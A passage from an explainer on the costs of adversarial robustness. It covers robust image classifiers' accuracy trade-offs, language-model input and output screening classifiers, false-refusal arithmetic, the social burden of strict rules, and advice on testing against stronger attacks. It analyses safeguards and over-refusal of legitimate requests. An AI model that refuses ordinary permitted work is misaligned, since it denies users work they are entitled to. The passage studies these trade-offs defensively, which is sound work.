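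A defender can weigh the loss against the gain with the break-even formula used for the spam filters. If an ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, an average robust model on CIFAR-10 would be 7.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network when nobody attacks and 53.4 points more accurate under attack. The robust model would therefore be the better choice if more than about 12% of images were attacked. This threshold is about 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100. All three thresholds would be higher if the ordinary network classified some attacked images correctly.

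Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack have both improved over time. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Among the robust ImageNet models tested on a sample of 1,000 images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one scored 79.1% on clean images and 53.1% under AutoAttack, while another scored 75.3% and 38.8%. A defender may therefore be able to improve both measures by choosing a better model.

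*Robust Alignment* (2026) likewise reports a training method that improves accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, compared with earlier methods of adversarial training. This shows that the earlier methods gave up more accuracy than necessary, but not that a classifier can be made robust without losing accuracy relative to ordinary training.

### Screening a language model's inputs and outputs

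Companies also use classifiers to screen requests to a language model and its answers. A false positive here means refusing a legitimate request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system for Anthropic's model Claude, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. To estimate the extra computation, the developers measured the average length of 1,000 random input-output pairs from Claude.ai traffic. They concluded that the classifiers did not add significantly to the cost of running the model.

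The rarer misuse is, the more legitimate requests a screening system refuses for each harmful one it stops. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the system stops 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Screening is then worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through does more than about 53 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. That may well be true of requests for help with a dangerous weapon, but not of requests for mildly rude text.

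Using two classifiers makes the choice harder, because honest users as well as attackers have to get past both. If each classifier wrongly stopped a different 0.5% of legitimate requests, together they would stop 1% of them.

Developers can measure false refusals on ordinary traffic if the sample is large enough. At a true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 legitimate requests would contain five false refusals on average, but the count could easily be two or nine by chance. A sample of ordinary traffic that size would usually contain no harmful requests, so developers need a separate test of robustness. Anthropic's developers used thousands of hours of red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

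### Who pays for strictness?

The defender's error rate doesn't show whom a stricter classifier burdens. Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, study institutions that tighten a decision rule because people adapt to it. They prove that any resulting gain for the institution increases the social burden, a measure of the effort or expense imposed on the people being classified. Disadvantaged groups can bear a disproportionate share of this burden.

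The test that qualified people can pass with 50 points illustrates this. Suppose passing is worth 2 to everyone, and each extra point costs most people 1. With the stricter pass mark of 52, qualified people with scores between 50 and 52 have to pay for extra points. If each point costs people in a poorer group 2, they can afford only one, so qualified people in that group with scores between 50 and 51 fail, while equally qualified people from the richer group pass.

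Honest email senders in the threshold example don't adapt, so a threshold of 8 blocks legitimate mail from people whose ordinary messages look somewhat like spam. A screening classifier probably has a similar effect on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as chemistry teachers.

This conflict doesn't justify every strict rule. A provider that had overestimated spammers and set the threshold at 6 could help both itself and honest senders by raising it to 8. Replacing the fixed threshold of 8 with a secret random one would also help both.

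### Choices for someone building a classifier

Designers need to estimate the relative harm of the two kinds of error before choosing a classifier, because a small change in it can greatly change which classifier is best. In the threshold example, the best fixed threshold jumps from 8 to 10 once a false positive does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a missed spam.

The defender also has to estimate what attackers gain and what their changes cost them. A limit of 8/255 per pixel makes it easy to compare image classifiers, but it isn't an estimate of any real attacker's costs. When the estimate is uncertain, overestimating and underestimating the attacker's gain may not be equally harmful. Suppose false positives and false negatives count equally, and the provider sets the threshold at 8 because it believes a delivered spam email is worth 2 to the spammer. If the true value is 1, the error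 is 10% instead of the 5% that a threshold of 9 would give. If the true value is 3, the error is 22.5% instead of the 15% that a threshold of 7 would give. Underestimating the value by one unit therefore raises the error by 7.5 points, while overestimating it by one unit raises the error by 5.

Refitting in small steps can avoid some of the damage from fitting the latest attack too closely. If the provider in the threshold example moves the threshold by only 0.1 at each refit, the threshold falls from 10 until it alternates between 8.0 and 8.1. The error after spammers adapt is then 10% or 10.75%, compared with about 14% or more when the provider refits completely. But small steps wouldn't help in the game with one spam email, where they would still lead to the Nash weight, which leaves the defender worse off than the weight it would commit to.

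Finally, the defender should test the classifier against attacks that weren't used in training. Robey and colleagues trained a network against a fast, single-step attack. At the end of training, the network classified 94% of images correctly under that attack and none under a stronger one. Even a test with many steps can be too easy. One ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* scored 48.4% against a 100-step attack and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

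The test must also give simulated attackers the same access to the model that real attackers have. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate when a seven-step attack used the network itself, 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used a copy with only ordinary training. Fenaux and colleagues treat attacks that use or query the deployed model as Stackelberg games, and attacks that rely on a substitute as simultaneous games. If spammers can probe a provider's filter, the provider should therefore not rely on results from substitute models. It also needs to simulate spammers who want to sell something, not only attackers who are limited in how far they can change an input.
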